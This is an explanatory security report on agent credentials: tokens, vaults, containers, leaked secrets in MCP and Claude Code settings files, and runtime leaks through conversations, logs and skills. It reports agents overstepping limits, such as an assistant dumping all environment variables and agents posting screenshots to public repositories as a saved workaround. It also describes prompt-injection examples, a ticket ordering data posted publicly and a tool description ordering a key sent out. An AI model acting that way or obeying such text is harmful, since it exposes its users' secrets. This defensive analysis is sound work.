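# Hardening AI agent deployments: common configuration weaknesses in secrets vaults, identity providers and containers

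## What parts make up an agent deployment, and where do its credentials travel?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other software. A chatbot can explain how refunds work, but an agent can also look up the order, pay the refund and write to the customer. To do this it needs access to the company's systems, which nearly always requires a credential, meaning any value that proves the right to use something, such as a password, key or token. Hardening a deployment means choosing its settings so that a mistake or an attack affects as little as possible. Much of the work concerns infrastructure that companies were using long before agents: the vaults that store credentials, the identity providers that issue and check them, and the containers in which programs run.

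In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) describe an agentic architecture as one that takes in instructions, fetches more context based on them, processes what it finds, possibly acts, and returns a response. The fetching can repeat many times within one request, and each round may need a credential.

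### The parts

The language model takes in text and returns text, so it cannot open a file or query a database by itself. A surrounding program, the host, sends the model the user's request with a list of available actions, performs any action named in the reply, and appends the result to the text for the next round. The host normally sends the whole text back to the model each time, so a password that enters it once tends to remain visible to the model for the rest of the conversation.

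An agent acts through tool servers, programs that each offer a few operations such as "find a customer" or "open an issue". Most now follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format for connecting hosts to tools. A tool server may run on the same machine as the host or elsewhere on the internet. The MCP documentation describes an architecture in which each server receives only the context it needs and the full conversation history stays with the host. This limits what a poorly written or malicious server can read, but it also makes the host the one place where material from every server ends up together.

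An identity provider, such as Okta or Microsoft Entra ID, checks who someone is and issues a credential that proves it. A secrets vault stores credentials, releases them under a policy and logs each release. A container is an isolated group of processes that shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the machine. The strength of the isolation depends on the container's settings.

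### What a credential permits

Agent deployments rely heavily on bearer tokens. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, define a bearer token as one that any holder can use in the same ways as any other holder, without further proof.

Anyone who holds a token can use it, so the harm from a stolen one depends on its limits. The usual limits are scope, audience and lifetime, and a hotel key card has all three. Its scope is the list of things it opens, such as one room and the gym. Its audience is the one hotel where it works, and its lifetime ends at noon on the day of departure. Each limit on a token holds only if the service receiving it checks that limit. Jones and Hardt list among the threats an attacker who takes a token meant for one service and presents it to another that mistakenly accepts it. Many API keys, fixed strings that a program sends to a service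 with each request, have none of these limits. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, describes them as broad and unscoped, and reports that people often leave them readable in configuration files, markdown files and logs.

OAuth is a standard that lets a user or organisation grant a program limited access without sharing a password. Someone who connects a new calendar app to an existing email account has probably used it: they log in with the email provider, press "allow", and the app receives a token instead of the password. MCP uses OAuth for remote tool servers, although the protocol leaves authorization optional. The Agentic AI Foundation distinguishes between issuing tokens and checking them. The authorization server, which is often the company's identity provider, determines who is asking and what access they have. The tool server must still validate the token,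 confirm that the token was issued for it and enforce the scope. The limits on access hold only if both servers do their part correctly.

Delegated access means that an agent acts for a named user and the token records both. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) distinguishes this from impersonation, in which the service that receives the token cannot tell the agent from the user. An agent that runs on a laptop under its owner's account impersonates the owner by default, and NIST warns that this setup makes it hard to hold anyone to account for what the agent did.

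Standards for recording both an agent and the person it acts for remain unfinished. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an individual's draft, McGuinness (2026) argues that existing specifications supply the building blocks but no consistent way to represent an agent acting for a person. The NIST NCCoE project *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", where the concept paper had "AI") is still collecting comments.

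### One request, followed to the database

Suppose a company's support staff use an agent that reads the customer database and opens issues (fault reports or requests for work) and pull requests (proposed code changes) on GitHub, where the company keeps its source code. Maya, a support worker, asks the agent why a customer paid twice and requests that it file a bug if the company's software was the cause.

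The route to the database follows a pattern that Lynch and Panchal wrote for users of HashiCorp's vault in *Secure AI agent authentication using HashiCorp Vault dynamic secrets*. Their demonstration uses a product catalogue where Maya's company has customer records. HashiCorp sells the vault, so the pattern runs through it, but the design is careful, which makes it a good example for counting the copies of each credential.

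1. Maya opens the support page, which sends her browser to Entra ID to log in. Her password goes to Entra ID alone. Entra ID returns a code, and the web application trades the code over a separate connection for an access token that carries her name and her group memberships. The web application now holds a bearer token.

2. The web application calls the agent program and passes along Maya's question and her token. A second copy of the token now sits in the agent program's memory. Another appears if someone has set the logging to record such calls in full. In the sample logs the web application's entry contains the question and no token.

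3. The agent program checks the token and exchanges it at Entra ID for a new one, which is valid for the database tool server and names both Maya and the agent. For this the agent must prove its own identity. The sample request does so with a client secret, in effect a password that belongs to the agent, and somebody has to store that password where the agent program can read it.

4. The model's reply names an action, "find this customer's payments", and the agent program calls the tool server with the new token in a header, a labelled line at the top of a web request. The rules in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) forbid putting the token in the web address, which servers are likely to log, as Jones and Hardt had already warned. The tool server now has a copy too. Security guidance from Model Context Protocol (2026) covers the theft of tokens that a client stores or that a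 server caches or logs.

5. The tool server presents the token to the vault. The vault checks that Entra ID issued it for this tool server at the request of this agent, matches Maya's groups to a policy, and returns a token of its own.

6. With the vault's token, the tool server requests a database login. The vault creates a fresh username and password (a dynamic secret) and deletes them after a set time. The vault's audit log records the request, but in place of each secret value it holds a keyed hash, a kind of fingerprint from which nobody can practicably recover the original. An operator who already knows a value can compute its fingerprint and search the log for it.

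7. The tool server queries the database and returns the rows. The login stays behind in the tool server's memory. The rows enter the conversation, where the model reads them and the host keeps them.

Answering one question uses five credentials: Maya's access token, the agent's client secret, the exchanged token, the vault's token and the database login. In this design, ordinary program code handles all five, and the model needs none of them. Lynch and Panchal's sample exchange still depends on a static credential, the client secret, so their conclusion that the architecture eliminates the risks of static credentials goes a little far. The secret helps verify who is making the exchange. Jones and colleagues point out that without such a check, anyone holding a stolen token could trade it for others.

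The sample data also show that credentials can last longer and permit more than a task needs. The exchanged token's timestamps make it valid for about 85 minutes. In the sample logs, which come from another day, the agent answers about six seconds after the web application calls it. The example token in the token exchange standard lasts one minute. The sample request asks for permission to read products, but the sample token also permits listing, writing and deleting them. When the sample user types "list all products", the vault issues a login from a role called "readwrite". Demonstrations tend to have generous settings, so these examples don't show how companies configure their systems. The readwrite login, however, follows from the design. The vault receives the user's groups but not the question, so Maya gets whatever access her group has unless someone defines narrower roles for particular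 tools.

Revoking a token can leave a similar gap, because exchanging it creates a new token that does not depend on the old one. Jones and colleagues note that revoking the first generally does not revoke the second. If the company revokes Maya's token at three o'clock, the new one may keep working until it expires.

The GitHub half of the request is simpler but less secure. Under the MCP rules, a tool server that runs locally as a process beside the host should take its credentials from its environment instead of using OAuth. So the company puts a GitHub token in the container's start-up settings, and the GitHub tool server reads it from an environment variable, a named value that the operating system gives a program when it starts. Other programs that start in the same container normally inherit the value. The token belongs to the company's automation account, so when the agent files Maya's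 bug, GitHub's records show that account instead of Maya. The token has no six-second or 85-minute limit, and it expires only if somebody chose an expiry date.

### How an agent differs from a program with the same access

Suppose the company also runs an ordinary program, with the same database login, that prints a list of unpaid invoices each night. An engineer can read its code and write down every query it will ever send. Nobody can do that for the support agent, because the model picks its actions while it runs, based on what it has just read. Booth and colleagues ask industry how to establish the least access an agent needs when nobody can fully predict its actions at deployment. In its blog post, NIST warns that an agent with a broad instruction may try several routes to its goal, including routes that use credentials somebody forgot to remove, but gives no example.

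Agents also read text from outsiders, such as support tickets, which anyone with an email address can send. Prompt injection is text in this material that the model takes as an instruction. For example, a ticket might end by asking for the customer list to be posted in a public GitHub issue, and that one sentence may be enough to make an agent misbehave. The invoice program could keep the same ticket in its database for years without effect, because it only stores and prints words, and making it misbehave would generally take a defect in its code.

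The sentence can also come from a tool rather than a customer. Docker's *How to Secure AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a hidden instruction in a tool's description, the text that explains the tool to the model, telling it to read a private key and include it in the answer. Docker adds that the agent cannot distinguish legitimate instructions from injected ones. That is too strong, since models decline many such instructions, but a limit enforced by the surrounding software is a stronger protection than a model's habit of declining. Docker has an interest in this point because it sells isolated environments for agents. It also reports from its own survey that 45% of organisations struggle to ensure that their agents' tools are secure, which measures how hard they find the job, not how many of the tools are unsafe.

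The last difference is in what gets stored. Programmers decide in advance what the invoice program logs, but an agent's history contains whatever the agent read, including any credential in a customer record or error message. The host may keep that history, or a memory drawn from it, for later sessions. Docker advises teams to keep secrets out of memory and conversation, where an injected instruction could extract them. It also advises them, in the same guide, to log every tool call with its parameters and outcome. Both pieces of advice are sound, but they conflict, because a complete log will also contain any secret passed in a parameter.

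NIST's post describes most of these problems as familiar. Shared passwords, long-lived keys and overly broad access have troubled identity management for decades, and the post mostly recommends applying existing standards. It seems right about where the weaknesses come from, but agents add speed and give outsiders a way to steer a program that already has credentials.

### Misconfigurations and software flaws

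If a credential leaks along Maya's route, the cause may lie with the company that runs the agent or with the firm that wrote the software. *The Common Configuration Scoring System (CCSS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2010), a NIST report on rating the severity of weaknesses, defines a software flaw as an unintended error in design or coding, and a configuration issue as the use of settings that harm the software's security. The company can correct its own settings, but it can do little about a flaw except replace the software or wait for the vendor to fix it.

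In the running example, the agent works on one repository (a project's store of code), but its GitHub token reaches every repository. This is a misconfiguration, and the company can correct it the same afternoon. A tool server whose code never checks a token's audience has a flaw, because the MCP rules require that check, and whoever maintains the code has to fix it. The two can look identical from outside. For example, the vault in Lynch and Panchal's pattern has a setting that lists the audiences it accepts, and an operator who adds an unrelated service to that list creates much the same exposure with no defect in the software. An unsafe vendor default that the operator never changes also counts as a misconfiguration, though the vendor shares the blame.

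Scarfone and Mell have another category, feature misuse, for weaknesses that come with a useful feature because its designers trusted something they could not guarantee. Their example is an email program that displays formatted messages, which can contain misleading links. Of their categories, this one fits prompt injection best. An agent that handles support tickets is useful because it reads them and acts on them, and no single setting removes the danger without limiting that ability.

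According to Scarfone and Mell, configuration issues never disappear entirely, because many secure settings reduce functionality and some weaken security in another way. Locking an account after one wrong password stops guessing, but it also lets an attacker lock out every user by entering one wrong password for each account. Token lifetime involves a similar tradeoff. A token that lasts one minute is of little use to a thief, but an agent that works for an hour must keep renewing it, and the longer-lived credential it uses to do so has to be stored somewhere.

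## Where are agent credentials left exposed in files?

Agent deployments often store credentials in plain text files. The host needs a list of tool servers to start and a way to log in to each one, and the quickest way to provide both is to type the keys into a settings file. Once the agent works, people have little reason to open the file again. The keys are then exposed wherever someone copies the file, such as to a code repository, a container image or a colleague's laptop.

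The scale is easiest to see on GitHub, where anyone can read public repositories. In *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new hardcoded secrets, or credentials written directly into files, in the public commits (saved sets of changes to a project) of 2025, 34% more than in 2024. GitGuardian sells secret-detection software, and the count comes from its own detection engine. Some of its detectors look for the known format of one service's keys, such as a fixed prefix. Others look for passwords and private keys that have no standard format, judging by how random a string looks and what surrounds it. A machine-learning filter then discards strings that resemble secrets but probably open nothing. GitGuardian re-ran the improved filter on its data back to 2021, so the growth shouldn't come from a change in filtering. Public commits grew faster, by 43% to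 1.94 billion, so the average commit leaked slightly fewer secrets in 2025 than in 2024.

### Configuration files

Hosts that use MCP commonly read their list of tool servers from a plain-text JSON file. The entry for the support agent's GitHub server would list the program to start and the token to give it. The tool server reads the token from its environment, which keeps it out of the program's code, but the host often fills that environment from the same JSON file, so the token is still stored in readable text.

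GitGuardian found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub in 2025, and 2,117 of them (8.8%) worked when it detected them. They commonly included keys for search services, database logins and tokens for tools such as Figma and Notion. GitGuardian partly blames setup guides. Quickstart pages for popular tool servers show the key typed into the configuration file, and examples for the Postgres database include a complete address with username and password. Anyone who follows such a guide stores a credential in the file, and committing that file to a public repository exposes it.

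Many projects also have a .env file, a list of names and values that a program loads when it starts. It separates secrets from code so that developers can share the code safely, which works only if they don't share the .env file too. But colleagues pass .env files to one another to get a project running, and copying a whole project folder usually copies the .env file with it.

### Commands that a user approved once

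Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks its user for permission before it runs most shell commands. Suppose an engineer at Maya's company asks it to look something up in the customer database, and it proposes a command that contains the database password. The engineer, tired of prompts, picks "Yes, and don't ask again", and Claude Code saves a rule in settings.local.json inside the project folder. If the rule records the exact command, the file now contains the password.

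Claude Code adds this file to a list of files that Git ignores, but it uses the engineer's personal list, which stays on one computer. The protection fails if a colleague works on a copy of the project elsewhere, if the folder becomes a Git repository only later, or if someone has already committed the file.

In early November 2026, the security firm Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of the file in 103,617 GitHub repositories, according to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*. Of these, 1,122 copies, or 1.1%, held at least one secret. Together they held 1,379 distinct secrets, including 379 database passwords, 43 logins for public servers and 23 Amazon cloud keys. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that the study's headline figure of 2,539 also includes 1,160 secrets from older versions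 of the file, from a shared settings file that teams commit on purpose, and from saved agent conversations. Apiiro did not test whether any of the credentials worked, but one organisation that it notified confirmed that its key had been live.

On 9 November, GitGuardian published a count of everything developers had pushed to GitHub since January 2025, including files they had since removed, whereas Apiiro counted what was publicly visible on the days it looked. Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) gives GitGuardian's total as 31,088 distinct secrets, of which 5,343 worked when GitGuardian detected them. The monthly number peaked at 12,535 in April 2026 and fell to 959 in October, and GitGuardian doesn't know why.

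Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on Hacker News that the company was looking into ways to prevent this. He also argued that people must have created and committed the exposed copies by hand, because Claude Code puts the file on the ignore list when it creates it. GitGuardian reviewed about 3,000 cases and found every secret in a rule with exactly the form that the permission prompt writes, which is evidence against the files having been created by hand. Cherny is partly right that people committed them, since a person normally oversees a commit. But Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that Claude had co-authored a commit that changed the file in 539 of the 1,105 affected repositories.

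The same file also leaves developers' computers through npm, a registry where they publish JavaScript packages, because a package can include whatever is in the project folder. For *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys*, the security firm Lakera built a scanner to look for the file in these packages. It checked about 46,500 packages, as SecurityBrief reported, and found 428 copies of the file, 33 of which contained credentials. That is about one file in thirteen, compared with roughly one in ninety in Apiiro's study. The npm sample is small and the detectors differ, so neither rate is a good estimate for files that never left a developer's laptop.

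### Why scanners miss a password inside a command

Scanners can recognise a GitHub token almost anywhere because it has a fixed prefix followed by a long random string. A database password may be a word that somebody made up, so when it appears in a command as the value of an option, it looks like any other word, and Apiiro found that scanners mostly miss it. Scanners could in principle include rules for each command that takes a password, but there are many such commands, and looser rules produce more false alarms.

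Apiiro ran two popular free scanners over the 1,122 files. Gitleaks flagged 564, TruffleHog flagged 643, and both missed 215. Both scanners flagged only 300 of the same files, about a quarter of the total. A Lakera researcher quoted in TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) says existing tools are good at finding known patterns in source code, whereas these credentials sit inside approved commands in an AI tool's settings. A clean result from one scanner is therefore weak evidence that these files contain no credentials.

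### Conversations, memory and notes

Agents can also leave credentials in the files they write. A saved conversation can contain any credential the agent read, and many agents also keep memory files or leave notes for the next session. Apiiro found credentials in committed transcripts, memory files, and handoff and deployment notes. It also found them in the automatic-approval settings of Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, so the problem extends beyond Claude Code.

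In January 2026 OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent, became the fastest-growing project in GitHub's history. Within days GitGuardian had detected more than 180 secrets in workspaces that its users had made public. One was a token that gave access to all of a healthcare company's internal documentation, and another gave full control of a financial technology start-up's servers. An agent's workspace looks more like a folder of notes than a password file, so users may publish it without realizing that it contains credentials.

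Credentials are also exposed in other text that agents read. GitGuardian reports that 28% of the internal leaks it recorded in 2025 occurred entirely outside code, in services such as Slack and Jira, where people paste keys to fix something quickly. An agent with permission to search those services can read the same messages.

### Container images

A container starts from an image, a package of all the files that the program needs. Developers build the image from a short recipe, which often copies in the whole project folder. If the folder contains a .env file, every credential in that file becomes part of the image. If a developer types a key into the recipe itself, the key may also show up in the image's published description, even though no file in the image contains it.

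Docker Hub is a public library of such images. *Thousands of Exposed Secrets Found on Docker Hub, Putting Organizations at Risk* (Morag, 2025) describes a scan by Flare, which sells monitoring for leaked data. Flare searched images uploaded in November 2025 for fifteen kinds of key and found at least one in 10,456 images, about 42% of which contained five or more. Keys for AI models were the most common type, at almost 4,000. Morag traced the most serious findings to 205 accounts and linked 101 of those to identifiable companies. Some company secrets came from personal accounts, including one that probably belonged to an employee or contractor of a Fortune 500 firm. The firm's own monitoring would be unlikely to cover such an account.

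About a quarter of the developers removed the exposed secret within a day or two, but most of those did not revoke it, so anyone who had copied the key could keep using it. The exact percentage is unclear because Morag says in one place that 75% of those who removed a secret left it working, and in another that 25% removed a key without revoking it.

Flare does not say how many images it scanned, so its count cannot be converted to a rate. Rates from other scans vary with the sample. Paganini (2023), in *Thousands of secrets lurk in app images on Docker Hub*, reports that Cybernews found secrets in 54% of the 10,178 images it analysed. GitGuardian found them in 18% of the images on privately run registries left open to the internet. An image count can also overstate the number of secrets, because new versions of an image may repeat the secrets in old ones. GitGuardian found a single Cloudflare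 token in 559 versions of one image.

A credential found in a container image is somewhat more likely to work than one found in exposed code. GitGuardian found that 15% of the secrets in images on open registries were usable, against 12% of those in exposed repositories on GitLab, another code-hosting system. For tokens that give access to code-hosting services, the figures were 40% and 2%. GitGuardian attributes the difference between images and code to images being closer to the systems in daily use.

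### Commit history

Git keeps every earlier version of a project, so a token that an engineer commits and later deletes remains in the history and in every copy made in between. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* notes that hundreds of the secrets in Apiiro's study existed only in the history, in files that developers had since deleted. Rewriting the history is not a reliable fix for a public project. As the newsletter tl;dr sec points out, a service called GitHub Archive logs public commits, including ones that developers try to erase.

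Leaked credentials often keep working for years, so old leaks remain a risk. GitGuardian retested the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 and found that nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and more than 64% still worked in January 2026. The sample excludes secrets that had already stopped working in 2022 and kinds that GitGuardian cannot test.

Coding agents now write many of these commits. GitGuardian found that 3.2% of the 2025 commits naming Claude Code as co-author leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. From April onward, however, Claude Code's commits were about twice as long on average, so the rate per line may have been similar. The difference also disappeared during the year. Claude Code's rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits and fell to 13 by December, about the same as for people working without it. The yearly average of 3.2% is slightly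 higher than the August peak, which is impossible if GitGuardian counted both the same way, so the comparison is only precise enough to say "roughly double". GitGuardian also warns against blaming the tool alone, since people still decide what to accept and publish.

GitGuardian found at least one hardcoded secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories in its data, compared with 5.6% of public ones. It suggests that developers take less care when they think nobody outside can see their code. An agent that works on a company's private code has access to any secrets in it, and so does anyone who manages to steer the agent.

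### Developer machines and build servers

Outsiders can rarely count the credentials on engineers' own computers, but data stolen by a worm made it possible. Shai-Hulud 2, which spread through npm packages in November 2025, searched each computer that installed an infected package and posted the credentials it found in public GitHub repositories. GitGuardian analysed the stolen data from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 unique secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as command-line settings, editor configuration, build output and tool caches. Around 30% of the machines held more than ten secrets and 5% held more than a hundred.

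Of the machines behind these figures, 59% were build servers, which test, package and release code automatically, although GitGuardian presents the figures as describing developer workstations. A build server needs credentials to fetch private code and publish the result, and the build system typically passes them as environment variables. An agent running there can inherit them. Microsoft (2026) found that Claude Code's GitHub integration could read the build's API key until Anthropic blocked that access. All the machines had installed an infected package, so they are not a random sample. GitGuardian considers its totals conservative because the worm did not search agents' memory folders.

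### What the counts cannot show

Counts of leaked credentials depend on what the detector recognises. GitGuardian's count of leaked AI-service keys rose by 81% in 2025, to 1,275,105, but the company also added many detectors for AI services that year. It acknowledges that strings it would once have classed as generic are now attributed to a particular provider, so some of the growth is probably relabelling.

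A secret found in a scan may have expired years ago or belong to a test account. According to Menow's *Claude Code*, a French account of the Apiiro study, the researchers classified each value only by its format and context. Testing can show which secrets still work, but GitGuardian holds 1.3 million that it has no means of testing, and it rates 17,000 of those as critical. It also considers about a tenth of the working ones low-impact. The 2,117 working MCP credentials are therefore a better guide to immediate danger than the full 24,008, though 2,117 is probably too low.

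GitGuardian, Apiiro, Flare and Lakera all sell security products, so they benefit from reporting large numbers. GitGuardian deserves some credit for publishing the subset of credentials that worked and for reporting that Claude Code's leak rate had returned to normal, since neither helps its sales. None of these counts measures harm, because a leaked password means only that somebody could have logged in. Finding out whether anybody did requires the records of the service that the password opens.

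### Fixes for stored secrets

The most useful change is to store a reference to the credential instead of its value. The configuration file then contains the name of an environment variable or a vault entry, and the program receives the real credential only when it starts. A team can publish such a file without exposing the credential. Engineers can likewise type a variable's name in commands instead of the password. But if the variable gets its value from a .env file in the same folder, the secret is still stored in a file. GitGuardian recommends variables that a secrets manager fills. Morag similarly advises keeping secrets out of images and supplying them when the container starts.

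Apiiro also advises users to approve a pattern of commands rather than one literal command, so that Claude Code has no password to save. However, a pattern broad enough to be convenient may also permit commands the user did not intend to allow.

Ignore rules should go in the project's .gitignore file, where they cover everyone who copies the repository, unlike the personal list that Claude Code uses. They have no effect on a file that Git already tracks, so somebody has to remove that file from tracking first. GitLab suggests also adding a server rule that rejects any push adding a file with the forbidden name. This rule doesn't depend on recognising a password, so it suits cases like the 215 files that both scanners missed. However, it checks only newly added files, and a rule set for a whole group of projects applies only to projects created afterwards. Container builds need their own exclusions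 because Docker reads .dockerignore instead.

Scanning for secrets works best before a commit leaves the engineer's computer, while the secret can still be fully removed. A check on the server can then reject any push that contains a recognisable key, whatever the file's name. Container images need a separate scan before upload, because a build can add files that were never in the repository.

After any leak, the first step is rotation, which means issuing a new credential and revoking the old one. Cleaning up the file comes second, because deleting it doesn't remove the copies. Many teams put off rotation because, as GitGuardian convincingly explains, a long-lived key sits in build systems, several repositories and a few images, and nobody can be sure what will break when it stops working. Rotation is much easier when files contain references to a vault instead of the credentials themselves.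 If the support agent's GitHub token exists only in the vault, the company replaces it there, restarts the agent, revokes the old token and searches GitHub's records for anything the old token did between the leak and its revocation.

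## How do secrets leak while an agent is running?

An agent can read a settings file on an engineer's computer even if the file is kept out of public repositories. Agents often open such files because the settings may explain a failure. Whatever an agent reads becomes part of its conversation, which the host sends to the company that runs the model. A credential in the file can therefore leave the engineer's company during ordinary work, without an attack or a careless commit.

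### How a password gets into the conversation

Suppose an engineer at Maya's company asks a coding agent why a test cannot connect to the database. The model generates a request for the project's .env file, and the host runs a command that prints it. Besides the relevant database password, the file contains an unrelated payment key and email login. The command prints to standard output, a stream of text that normally appears on the screen, and the host adds that text to the conversation so that the model can read it. The host then sends all three credentials to the model provider in the next round and in every later one.

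Tool servers create the same risk. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* that whatever a tool returns, including error messages, goes into the model's context (the text the model reads). For example, a failed database connection can produce an error containing the database's full address, with its username and password.

Credentials also turn up in ordinary debugging output. In an audit of agent logs, Xia and Park (2026, *SlotGuard*) found an API key in a list of running programs printed by a debugging command. One entry showed the full command used to run an experiment, with the key written into it as a fallback value. Scanners that look for a name, an equals sign and a key can easily miss a key in that position.

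### Where the copies go

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) write in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* that a credential can spread from the conversation to history, logs, memory, generated code and error messages. They work for Corvic AI, which has its own vault product for agents, but the list follows from how hosts work. For instance, an agent that has seen a password may type it into a test script, which puts the password back in a project file.

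The model provider also has a copy. Xia and Park point out that a provider may retain, log or cache conversations even when it does not train on them. In 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's chats, though this was much less serious than leaking a password. A company that runs its own host for several customers has a similar risk, and in *MCP-38* (2026) Shen, Toyoda and Leung warn that such hosts may share a context between users' sessions.

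A team that checks only an agent's final answers can easily overlook leaks through logs and outside tools. *AgentLeak* (2026) tested five models in multi-agent systems and found almost nothing sensitive in their final answers. Yet the agents passed unfiltered sensitive data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios, and the rate for logs was consistently higher. The test covered sensitive data in general, so the rates for passwords may differ.

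Whether a secret is still stored in later sessions depends on the agent. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code, found five that keep nothing between tasks. Codex CLI extracts memories from past sessions, and OpenCode saves every message and tool output in a database so that users can resume their work. If OpenCode prints a .env file, the passwords in it will normally still be in that database days later.

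Agents can also reveal remembered information during unrelated work. *AgentTell* (2026), a study of agents that use web browsers, found that agents recorded a private fact in 93% of sessions when a task required it and in 26% when it did not. They later leaked recorded facts in more than 80% of cases. The facts were details such as a user's job, and a model may treat a password more carefully.

### A leak without an attacker

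NordLayer, a network-security company, says that its monitoring product AI Scout caught a coding assistant exposing passwords during routine work. According to TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, a quality assurance engineer asked the assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions pointed it to an environment file containing a GitLab access token, but the file also held production passwords, a token for an internal human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, and each time the contents went to an outside AI service.

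While working on a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, the assistant retrieved all the computer's environment variables instead, exposing more passwords. It then wrote, "I leaked secrets into this session's tool output", and recommended replacing them.

NordLayer's Vakaris Noreika offers two explanations: engineers often tell assistants to fetch credentials directly, and agents do not retain rules between sessions. The first fits this case better, because the project's instructions directed the assistant to the file. Retaining rules between sessions would not have helped unless somebody had also changed those instructions.

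This account of an unnamed company comes from one vendor, NordLayer, and TechRadar adds no independent confirmation. NordLayer benefits from stories about leaks that its product can catch. The account mentions no misuse of the passwords. Still, each step it describes is ordinary agent behaviour, and the audit by university researchers Xia and Park found the same kind of exposure.

Agents can also save an unsafe workaround and reuse it. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) describes findings by the security firm Glow Labs. Coding agents could not attach screenshots to a pull request from the command line, so some posted them in public repositories. At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved this method as a skill within a week and uploaded over a thousand images and recordings.

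### Skills that print credentials

A skill is a package of written instructions, usually with scripts, that an agent follows to do a particular job. People share skills through public marketplaces. Many agents run them directly on the user's computer, where a script can read the same environment variables and credential files as the agent.

*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) examined a random sample of 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on the marketplace SkillsMP in February 2026, narrowing the sample in three steps.

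1. They searched the descriptions and code for signs of credentials, such as known key prefixes. They then kept the skills whose description told the agent to do something with a credential or contained manipulative instructions, and those whose code passed a credential to a function that prints, saves or sends data. This left 3,156.

2. They ran each remaining skill with Claude Code in a separate container that held fake credentials, each with a marker unique to the skill. Every skill ran three times on an ordinary task and three times on material with a hostile instruction planted in it. The researchers kept the 1,427 skills that showed signs of a leak in at least two ordinary runs or one hostile run.

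3. Three researchers compared what each of these skills did with what its documentation promised. They cleared 907, where the skill needed to send the credential and said so. Their agreement was strong, at 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

The researchers found 1,708 separate issues in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample. They judged 437 of these skills to be careless and 83 malicious, and sorted the issues into ten patterns. If the sample is representative, about 5,200 skills on the marketplace leak credentials.

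| Origin | Pattern | What the skill does | Issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | Information exposure | Shows credentials in logs, debug output or responses | 1,007 |
| Careless | Hardcoded credentials | Contains its author's own keys or passwords | 249 |
| Careless | Insecure storage | Passes credentials in commands or web addresses | 110 |
| Careless | Artifact leakage | Leaves credentials in temporary files or command history | 5 |
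| Malicious | Remote exploitation | Gives an attacker control of the computer | 176 |
| Malicious | Defence evasion | Disguises its code from scanners | 116 |
| Malicious | Credential compromise | Steals keys or tricks people into revealing them | 28 |
| Malicious | Data exfiltration | Sends keystrokes or other data to an attacker | 12 |
| Malicious | Resource hijacking | Mines cryptocurrency | 4 |
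| Malicious | Persistence | Keeps the attacker's access open | 1 |

Information exposure makes up 73.5% of the careless issues, mostly because of debug logging. Developers print values while testing a script, and many forget to remove the line before publishing. The line does little harm on the developer's screen, but when an agent runs the script, the host copies the printed credential into the conversation. One skill for Google Workspace printed both an access token and the refresh token used to obtain new ones. Anyone who can get an instruction to an agent that has run the skill can then ask for the tokens.

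The 73.5% is the share of careless issues (1,007 of 1,371), although Chen and colleagues sometimes apply it to all issues. The share of all 1,708 issues is 59%. The 1,007 also include credentials in API responses, so debug logging accounts for somewhat less than either percentage.

The claim that 89.6% of the affected skills leak during normal use also looks too strong. The study's classification includes 237 careless skills that leaked in at most one of three ordinary runs and were counted because of the hostile runs. These skills are dangerous mainly when an outsider's text reaches the agent. The researchers also found signs of AI assistance in the commit messages of 72% of the hardcoded cases, but this does not show that AI tools cause the problem, because they give no figure for skills without hardcoded credentials.

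In other respects the study probably undercounts leaks. Its code analysis fully covered only Python and JavaScript, and it lost track of a credential once the code copied it into another variable. Ordinary scanners would find even fewer leaks, because in 76.3% of the affected skills the leak came from the description and the code together. For example, a description may tell the agent to pass the user's key to a function that quietly forwards it somewhere else.

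After Chen and colleagues reported their findings, SkillsMP removed all 83 malicious skills, and developers fixed 91.6% of the hardcoded cases. However, more than 50 forks, which are copies of a repository that other people control, still contained keys that developers had deleted from the originals. Revoking a key makes those copies of it useless, but a fork that still has a debug line will keep printing each new user's credentials.

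### Tool servers that log credentials

Yan and colleagues looked for similar leaks in 10,655 MCP servers from GitHub and public registries. They used source-to-sink analysis to trace data, without running the code, from where a program obtains it (the source) to where it gets out (the sink). Sources include password variables and .env files. Sinks include log entries, requests to other services and the results that a tool returns to the host. Their software, built on the code-analysis tool CodeQL, follows a value as the program copies it, passes it to a function or stores it in an object. It also filters out lookalikes such as "tokens_used", which is a count, not a secret.

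The software found private information, such as email addresses, phone numbers and credentials, in 6,657 servers and a leakage risk in 1,317, which is 12.4% of the total. Yan and colleagues checked 200 of the flagged servers by hand and confirmed 192; the other 4% were false positives. They also report seeing no false negatives, but checking flagged servers cannot reveal leaks that the software missed.

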